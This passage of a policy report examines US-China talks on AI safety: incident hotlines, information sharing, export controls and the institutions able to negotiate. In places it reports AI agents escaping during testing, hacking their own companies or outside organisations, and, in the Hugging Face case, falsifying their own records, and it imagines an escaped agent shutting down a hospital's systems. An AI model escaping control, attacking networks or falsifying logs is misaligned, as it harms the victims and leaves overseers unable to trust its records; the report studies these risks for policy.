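They also describe an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet warhead by mistake.

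Sheehan suggests deciding what to share by weighing how much safer a technique would make a model against how much more capable. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. The rule is sensible, but nobody can measure the two effects so exactly in advance, and a safety researcher and an intelligence officer would probably estimate them differently. Singer draws the line by subject, and argues that officials could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge of biology.

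Under Singer's limits, each side would probably learn little from the first exchanges that it could not learn from published guidance. Their main value would be what Sheehan calls mutual awareness. A government that knows nothing about the other's safeguards is likely to assume there are none, and may then think it too risky to have its own. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further and argues that both countries should publish their latest research on keeping AI under control. The think tank sees some benefit even if only the Americans publish, since a Chinese model that escapes control could harm Americans too.

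Work on verification would also address part of McGuire's argument. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Soviet experts worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War, and this helped later arms control agreements. If no one can yet verify limits on AI, technical experts could start on that problem before their governments negotiate any limits.

### Biological and cyber misuse

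Kimmel polled seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial talks on AI safety to find out which topics the two countries might make progress on despite their bad relations. The former officials had all taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each person gave twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for the chance that official talks would make real progress and one for how much the topic mattered in reducing serious risks.

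Both groups mostly thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They put only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. The other group was more optimistic about almost every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, four topics did best:

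- AI that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- Biosecurity controls on models.
- Risks from non-state actors.
- Nuclear risk.

Kimmel found only thirteen people, through professional contacts and referrals, so the exact ranking means little. The more interesting result is that people who had negotiated with Chinese officials expected less from them than people who mostly met Chinese experts did. This gives some support to McGuire. The results also fit Xiao's advice to begin with non-state actors.

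The two governments may find it hard to agree on the most effective precautions against biological misuse, even though neither would gain if criminals made a pathogen. Most Chinese models are open-weight, so users can download them and remove the developer's safeguards. Restricting such releases would be an obvious way to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, but MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to do this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They suggest that experts work on making open models safer instead, though they acknowledge that nobody has solved that problem.

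On cyberattacks, Xiao proposes that the governments identify types of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled operations. Fixing open-source software is a more practical start, because both countries use much of the same code and a published fix protects everyone. Sharing access to the best tools is harder. Anthropic gave Mythos to a group that grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, to help them strengthen their defences. The group included no Chinese institutions, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo wrote in the DigiChina forum that Washington should at least consider including China for defensive purposes, though he has also called the idea "politically radioactive". American testers could help China without giving it the model by reporting flaws to the software's maintainers.

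### Hotlines that worked and hotlines that did not

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 has a famous precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) says the two governments used it dozens of times. It carried written messages at first, so that each side had time to read carefully before replying. Soon after the Geneva talks, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) argued that Washington and Beijing should look to the past for ways to reduce the risks from AI.

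The record of American calls to China is much worse. Freeman and McFarland describe these cases:

| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001: US and Chinese military aircraft collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry does not answer for 12 hours |
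| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley uses the Defense Telephone Link | His counterpart takes the call |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, try to reach their counterparts | They get no response |
| 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin calls on the Defense Telephone Link | China refuses the call |

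Freeman and McFarland think Beijing often sees hotlines as seatbelts for a speeding driver, because they encourage the United States to take risks near China by making those risks seem safer. Chinese strategists may also want to use a crisis to gain an advantage, and a quick call to calm things down would make that harder. China's political system also slows communication, because lower officials will not talk to Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

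The 2020 exception suggests that the AI channel may work better for American warnings than for American complaints. Beijing took that call when it feared an imminent attack and wanted reassurance. It might therefore welcome a call saying that an American AI agent had got loose in Chinese networks, but be less keen to answer if a Chinese model had attacked an American power grid and Washington was calling to complain. This inference rests on very few cases.

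Several researchers have designed channels with these failures in mind. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, want civilian agencies to run one, because political disputes often interrupt military contacts. The State Department and CAISI could staff the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator could staff the Chinese end. The agencies would use the channel regularly for minor matters so that it would already be working in an emergency. The Defense Telephone Link would be too slow, because calls require 48 hours' notice.

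Freeman and McFarland favour another of Ruhl's ideas, a text system that lets an official acknowledge a message without giving a formal reply. A junior official in Beijing could then confirm that a warning had arrived without waiting for the leadership to decide what to say.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose supplementing the alerts with regular meetings, modelled on the ones the two countries' militaries hold on safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, share information and review each incident afterwards. The meetings would give them practice, but politics can interrupt these too. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues and the two countries' climate talks.

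### An attack on a hospital

Suppose an AI agent escapes during testing at an American company, breaks into a Chinese hospital's network and shuts down its patient records, without anyone having ordered it to. Chinese investigators see a skilled attack coming from American servers and have to decide whether it was an accident, a crime or an operation by US intelligence. To work out what happened and stop it, each government would need information that the other might prefer to keep private.

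| Question | Who would have to answer | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| What failed, and when? | China | The answer exposes a weakness in a hospital network |
| Where did the attack come from? | China | The evidence may show how Chinese agencies monitor networks |
| Whose agent was it, and what was its task? | United States | The company may face lawsuits and lose business |
| Which software flaw did it use? | United States | Chinese hackers could use the flaw elsewhere before anyone fixes it |
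| Is it still running, and how can the hospital block it? | United States | The answer may reveal what the model can do |

Neither government would have to hand over the model. The Americans could also send instructions for blocking the attack before giving full details of the flaw, which would help the hospital while limiting the danger of misuse.

Washington might not have the answers in time, so in this example the delay could come from the American side even if Beijing answered at once. Triolo told VOA that both governments first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to them. New York's law allows about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, and China also requires rapid reports. But IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the Trump administration had announced no mandatory federal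 reporting by November 2026, when its AI task force was still discussing how to encourage banks and energy firms to report AI-powered attacks. OpenAI and other companies had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late.

China would also want to know whether the attack was deliberate. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts and leave out arguments about who was responsible, which would make it easier to use. But whether the attack was deliberate is the question most likely to decide if China retaliates. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not an attack. The agent's records might not be enough, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs. Records from the company that owned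 the servers would be better evidence. A warning would be more believable if it reached Beijing before China complained, because a deliberate attacker would have little reason to send one.

Governments would have even less time if the target were military. Experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to judge the other government's intentions, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command networks. Another, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposes a separate military hotline for AI incidents.

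The hospital could as easily be American. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, lists the Chinese company Tencent among the developers whose agents have hacked their own companies or outside organisations, so Beijing might have to explain a similar accident. But if criminals had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it for the attack, Beijing could not stop them, because the developer could neither see what they were doing nor switch the model off. Beijing could still share its test results and any known weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

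## Beijing's account: equal terms and objections to US restrictions

The Chinese explanation for the gap in talks is that the United States asked for help with AI safety while cutting China off from AI technology, which gave Beijing little reason to trust the request. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai come closest to making this argument about the gap specifically, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They write that the second round of the Geneva dialogue was never put on the agenda after Trump took office, leaving the dialogue "effectively at a standstill". They also call chips the most readily verifiable test of each side's sincerity.

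Chinese officials do not appear to have said outright that American restrictions caused the gap in talks. They complain about the restrictions and say, often in the same statement, that China is willing to talk on equal terms. Most of those who link the restrictions to the gap are scholars and commentators. The complaint predates Trump's second term. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials were already unhappy about export controls when Biden's team first proposed talks.

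### Officials, newspapers and scholars

The official statements are short and general. On 9 September 2026, the Commerce Ministry said that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" based on equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In June, according to China Daily (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had said that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers". Neither statement explains what equality would mean in a meeting on a topic such as model testing.

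State media go further, though not always in the same direction. People's Daily is the Communist Party's official newspaper, so its commentaries are a good guide to what the Party wants people to think, but they are not government policy. On 1 June, two weeks after China announced the dialogue, it published a fairly friendly commentary. The piece called competition in AI natural, praised joint projects such as one between Lenovo and Nvidia, and expressed hope that the Americans would meet China halfway. It also accused "some people" in the United States of treating AI as a zero-sum game, and objected to investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. It said the world did not want an "AI Iron Curtain" (translated in Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*).

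By 25 June the tone was harsher. *AI for good* (2026), an article on the People's Daily website, accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry even though the leaders had agreed to talk. Its examples included a paid influencer campaign by an American lobby group and a bill in Congress to restrict research with Chinese institutions.

Other commentators distrusted the talks themselves. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) before the September summit, thought Washington wanted to use them to push through global rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage. Chen expected "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology. What the two governments agreed that month was close to this prediction.

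The scholars are more specific and generally more hopeful. Those who wrote most about the talks in 2026 include Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan. Such experts help shape the debate in China but do not state government policy, as aisafetychina points out. Sun argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the two countries should see each other as "co-risk bearers" instead of "technological competitors".

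### What equal terms would mean

Cai gave the fullest list of conditions in *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), which China Daily published on the last day of the Beijing summit in May.

Her first condition is that neither country should write the standards and then inspect the other. China could accept shared terms for risks, compatible formats for evaluations and an exchange of testing methods, but not one country's test results as an international standard. It would also refuse audits of training data, core engineering details or model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model.

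The worry about American standards has some basis. Bessent told Reuters in May that the United States would set its own best practices and values for AI models and then spread them to other countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan centre where Cai is deputy director. A few months after the Geneva talks, the United States also held a meeting of the safety institutes' network in San Francisco without inviting China, Geopolitechs notes.

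However, promises about a model are hard to verify if inspectors can't look inside it. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could become a way to gather intelligence on Chinese companies, so any inspection of a model's inner workings would probably be unacceptable to China. American companies would probably refuse Chinese inspectors too, so this obstacle would remain even if the two sides treated each other as equals.

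Cai's second condition is that safety must not become a pretext for holding back Chinese technology. She accepts talks on cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control and AI in nuclear command. But she objects to using security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

Chinese companies have a more concrete version of this request. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society describes his conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The main request he heard was for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying for this, while Huawei had accepted that it would stay on the lists.

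Several people told Graylin that the chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power has less for testing. This is possible, but it is also a convenient argument for people who want chips. A laboratory with more chips could use all of them to train a stronger model.

The third condition is a place for developing countries. Cai wants the UN, its technical agencies and groups such as BRICS to have a role, so that a few powers do not run AI governance alone. Beijing also has a strategic reason to want this. According to Geopolitechs, some analysts think a quick move towards a two-country arrangement, or "G2", would weaken China's position as a voice for the developing world. If Chinese officials share this concern, they had a reason unrelated to American restrictions to keep talks with Washington modest.

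Chinese experts disagree about this. A think tank essay from May, summarised by aisafetychina, argues that only China and the United States can lead other countries to an effective framework. Sun would combine the two approaches by extending the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia and then bringing it to the UN.

Equal terms would not remove Chinese doubts about whether American promises last. Many Chinese observers told Geopolitechs that Congress or a later president could undo an agreement, and that Washington might then use China's concessions as evidence that China was not complying. Graylin heard similar doubts in Shanghai. McGuire makes much the same complaint about China, which he thinks wants chips more than safety. But the Chinese doubters can cite a recent example, since the Biden administration agreed to a second round of AI talks and the Trump administration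 did not hold one.

### The disputes of 2026

Washington took several steps in 2026 that China could cite as evidence of bad faith, most of them after the two leaders agreed to a dialogue.

| Date | American measure | American reason | Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the May summit | White House memorandum on distillation | Foreign groups, mainly in China, are copying American models on an industrial scale | Distillation is a normal technique |
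| 12 June | Order suspending foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models | Someone might get around the safeguards against hacking | No known protest against the order itself, but a general complaint about limits on access |
| July | Threats of sanctions over distillation | Moonshot AI copied an Anthropic model | "AI hegemonism" |
| 8 September | Security agencies' warning about six Chinese AI companies | The companies are extracting abilities from American models | The charge is groundless and a double standard |
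| 16 November | New chip rule | Chinese firms avoid the export controls by renting chips abroad | "Economic coercion" |

The July dispute was about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI whose coding ability alarmed people in Washington. Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, and Bessent threatened sanctions, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot said the improvement came from its own changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic had released Fable 5 less than six weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, so any copying from Fable 5 must have been quick. But Anthropic had been complaining about Moonshot since February, when it linked the company to more than 3.4 million interactions with Claude models and hundreds of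 fraudulent accounts.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies in a joint advisory. The advisory only recommended defences to American companies, but it came five days after Xiao had urged against new restrictions just before a dialogue, and 12 days before the New York talks.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry argued that companies everywhere use distillation, that American firms also distil Chinese models, and that Washington was using its security agencies to protect private businesses. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

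The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the American complaint is about covert access through false accounts. Chinese developers release many of their models for anyone to build on, so an American company that learns from one of these is not doing the same thing. The ministry's stronger objection was that some American AI companies put broad geographical restrictions in their user agreements. Such restrictions don't justify fraud, but they leave Chinese developers with few legitimate ways to use the models they are accused of copying.

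The June order differed in that it applied to all foreign nationals, not China in particular. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend their access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including access for its own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Officials worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, could let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported that Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

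This is the weakest of the Chinese grievances. Hackers using powerful models were the danger Bessent wanted to discuss with Beijing, and the order also affected America's allies. Still, the order showed that Washington could cut foreigners off from AI models as well as chips, which would matter to a government already worried about depending on American technology.

The chip rule of 16 November affects China more. American controls used to cover shipping chips but not renting out computing power on chips in other countries. Under the new rule, suppliers anywhere need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if their owner later starts serving such customers.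 Sales of certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too, because US officials think people may divert them to China.

Rented chips are important to Chinese developers. Graylin reports that the most advanced Chinese models are still trained largely on foreign hardware that companies access through partners abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

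Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reported that China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against understandings between the two countries. The ministry may have been referring to an arrangement, described by The Business Times, in which Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. But American officials had complained for months that too few rare earth magnets were arriving, so each side could accuse the other of breaking the agreement first.

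Trump's remarks support the idea that his government had been holding back. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that he suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chen had predicted that Washington would contain China more openly after the midterm elections in early November, and the rule came about two weeks after them. Another likely reason for the timing is that Jensen Huang, who had opposed chip controls on China, had just resigned from Nvidia amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of the Singapore company.

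Even when Washington relaxed its controls, Beijing disliked the terms. In May the Commerce Department reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the US government would take a share of the revenue. The Fudan researchers write that this raised fears of tampering and hidden backdoors, and that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair access. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed H200 chips to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

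The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures over the November rule, while asking Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation". Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen two days later. Beijing had also gone ahead with the New York talks after the distillation advisory. These disputes may have made the talks less productive, but Beijing did not refuse to meet over any of them.

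China also applied pressure. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. She sees a cycle in which each government answers the other's security measures with its own.

### China's own proposals

Beijing put forward its own plans for governing AI while it was not meeting American officials. It had published the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in October 2023, less than two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The initiative supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Beijing's July 2025 action plan called for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements by Chinese officials and scientists.

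China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, reportedly including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy. WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai. Graylin describes its work as mainly training and infrastructure for developing countries, and Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years. WAICO therefore meets Cai's third condition better than it would address American concerns about dangerous models.

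Xi addressed those dangers on 17 July 2026, in his first speech at the World AI Conference. He said that because AI was advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He made a similar point at the White House two months later.

At home, the standards body TC260 has issued an AI Safety Governance Framework and updated it every year. The first version, in 2024, already discussed the risks of frontier models in some depth, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The second warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that it did little more in response than call for better assessment of security flaws. A third version followed in September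 2026, shortly before Xi went to Washington.

The framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that China's internet regulator had become cautious about new binding rules after regulating generative AI, and that it used the yearly updates to keep its influence.

### Concern about the risks, or a bid for influence

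MIRI, a research group in California that campaigns for international limits on AI, thinks the Chinese statements express a sincere wish to coordinate. Its best evidence is Xi's speech, because a warning from the top leader gives Chinese officials and companies a reason to take loss of control seriously. Paul Triolo, who was at the conference, called the remarks groundbreaking. An AI safety researcher there joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Some of MIRI's other evidence is weaker because it comes from scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi, who worry about AI causing human extinction but do not set policy.

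Graylin came back from the same conference less impressed. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means controlling information, and that companies treat it as a matter of compliance. Loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank had also ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Triolo was struck by how well Shanghai AI Lab now tests models, but saw little sign that it could demand access to a company's model before release.

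Some of this may already be out of date. In September 2026 China's AI regulator itself warned about loss of control and biological risks, as Concordia AI (2026) noted.

The proposals for international bodies look more like a bid for influence. WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai, and its membership excludes China's main critics. Graylin thinks people who see WAICO as a rival to the UN's work are right about Beijing's intentions. But he thinks its programmes would help developing countries in much the same way as a proposed UN fund, so he favours engaging with it. A government can worry about AI-enabled attacks and also want to organise the response.

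China introduced its own export controls on AI in 2026, although Concordia AI concluded in October that they would not end the release of open-weight models. China's use of such controls weakens its objection to technology controls in general, but not its complaint that Washington imposes them while asking for cooperation.

Beijing is concerned about the risks of AI but does not support slowing it down. Its foreign ministry called proposals to pace development "fear-mongering", and the safeguards Xi listed in July did not include a pause. Some Chinese experts told Geopolitechs that if Americans were really so worried, they should strengthen their own rules first instead of racing ahead.

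This rejection is some evidence against the theory that China talks about safety to hold the United States back. A country that is behind would gain from a pause that applied only to the country ahead. Chinese officials may have assumed that any slowdown would restrict their own companies too, which would conflict with the right to develop that People's Daily defended in June.

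## The shortage of agencies able to hold the talks

The fourth explanation for the gap is that neither government had an agency well suited to holding talks, even when both wanted them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) makes this case in the most detail. It appeared the month after Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue. The Asia Society accepts that mistrust and rivalry are the more fundamental problems, but thinks bureaucracy explains why cooperation can fail even when leaders want it.

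### Expertise without authority

To negotiate usefully about frontier models, a government needs people who can find out what a model can do and people who can promise that the state will act on that information. The Asia Society finds that in both countries these people work in different places, a problem it calls the expertise–authority gap.

Suppose the two governments wanted to agree that no company should release a model whose hacking ability exceeds a certain level. Testers would have to propose the level and a way to measure it, and somebody else would need the power to stop a release. No US agency clearly has that power. When officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026, they had to fall back on export-control law.

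The Asia Society lists five tasks that a government has to bring together. The table shows the main bodies that handle each one.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Energy Department and its laboratories, for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other research institutes |
| Judging threats to national security | National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies | Ministries of state security and public security; the armed forces |
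| Weighing the effects on industry | Commerce Department | Industry ministry; National Development and Reform Commission |
| Negotiating abroad | State Department; Treasury | Foreign ministry; Commerce Ministry |
| Committing the government | The president | Xi and the top Communist Party leaders |

### The offices behind the Geneva talks

The Asia Society writes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post held by one of its two American leaders survived the change of administration. It says the main reason was that generalists ran the channel, which needed an institution with technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

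This explanation is only partly convincing. The AI Safety Institute had technical knowledge and outlasted the Biden administration, as CAISI, but it did not keep up the contact with China. The Asia Society itself says that US officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese AI safety experts. An incoming president who wanted the talks could also have refilled the State Department post. The loss of these offices left Trump's officials with little to build on once they wanted a dialogue, but it does not show that they had wanted one earlier.

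### CAISI since 2025

CAISI, part of NIST within the Commerce Department, has more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, according to the Asia Society. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden years. All its arrangements with companies are voluntary, and it can make recommendations but cannot license models or block their release. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

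In 2026 the White House became more interested in model testing and took more control over CAISI. In April it forced out Collin Burns, the administration's chief model tester, four days after he became head of CAISI. The Washington Post reported that officials dismissed him after realising he used to work for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. The administration was feuding with the company at the time. It was also preparing to discuss dangerous models with China, and a Treasury official announced that month that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing.

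Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official indicated that the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of NIST, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

CAISI also lost much of its public role. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May, two days before the Beijing summit began. The White House had told CAISI to take it down, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal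 report. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

The technical work continued. CAISI kept testing models internally, and in the autumn the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark developed with it. The benchmark has 600 questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

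CAISI could therefore still supply experts for talks with China. But a Chinese institute looking for an American counterpart would have dealt with three heads of CAISI between April and July, none of whom could promise anything about when a model would be released.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's 2 June order on AI and cybersecurity was the administration's main attempt to organise model testing. He had been about to sign a nearly identical version in late May, with leading AI executives invited to the White House, but abruptly postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The main change was to the time the government would have with a new model, which is 30 days in the signed order. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive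 Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, with a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides.
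3. If the model does, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. The government therefore learns about dangerous models earlier but gains no new power to stop their release. An American negotiator could tell Chinese officials how the US government intends to test models, but could not promise that every American company would submit to the tests.

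The order also shifted influence away from CAISI. It does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role. The Wall Street Journal's sources called the order a win for Cairncross and Bessent, and said some officials were upset because they thought it assigned work CAISI was already doing to a new group.

There is a case for putting the NSA in charge, because it knows more than a civilian laboratory about how real attackers work, and because a published threshold might reveal what American hackers can do. But the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no qualified outsider can catch mistakes. It proposes that independent research centres already doing classified work for the Pentagon review the standards, while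 the agencies keep the final decision.

Secrecy is a further problem for talks with China. The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was final, but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). It had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. The administration later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

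Officials who will not show the framework to the American public are unlikely to show it to China. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would have to draw on less sensitive material, such as the published guidance from the network of safety institutes.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, while the talks may turn to biological weapons or loss of control. The Energy Department has part of the missing expertise. Since April 2024, the department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

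The Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for technical exchanges, because neither government wants the ability to build such weapons to spread. It considers cyberattacks harder to discuss, given American complaints about Chinese hacking and distillation. Bucknall and colleagues were more cautious because tests for these risks may contain secrets, but officials could probably compare which dangers they test for without revealing the tests.

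### What the October task force changes

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office serve with him, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

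The task force makes it clearer who coordinates AI policy. David Sacks gave up the post of White House AI adviser in March, and Trump had still not replaced him in July, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Clayton now has that role too. The Asia Society had hoped the post would go to someone who could draw on expertise and authority across the government.

The task force may also help the incident channel. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents, which could help because Washington can't warn Beijing about incidents it doesn't know about. But the task force has 120 days to write its report, so it is due around the start of February 2027, and any legal requirement would come later.

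The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* noted that Trump did not say what powers the task force would have. Reporters who described the charter did not mention the dialogue with China. Hindustan Times does not list Bessent, who leads that dialogue, among the members, though its list may be incomplete.

The choice of Clayton also gives the intelligence agencies a larger role. They had wanted more say in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. This gives model testing more authority, but it may make contact with Beijing harder. The Asia Society doubted that the NSA should join the first rounds of a dialogue because it is an intelligence agency, and the same doubt applies to Clayton.

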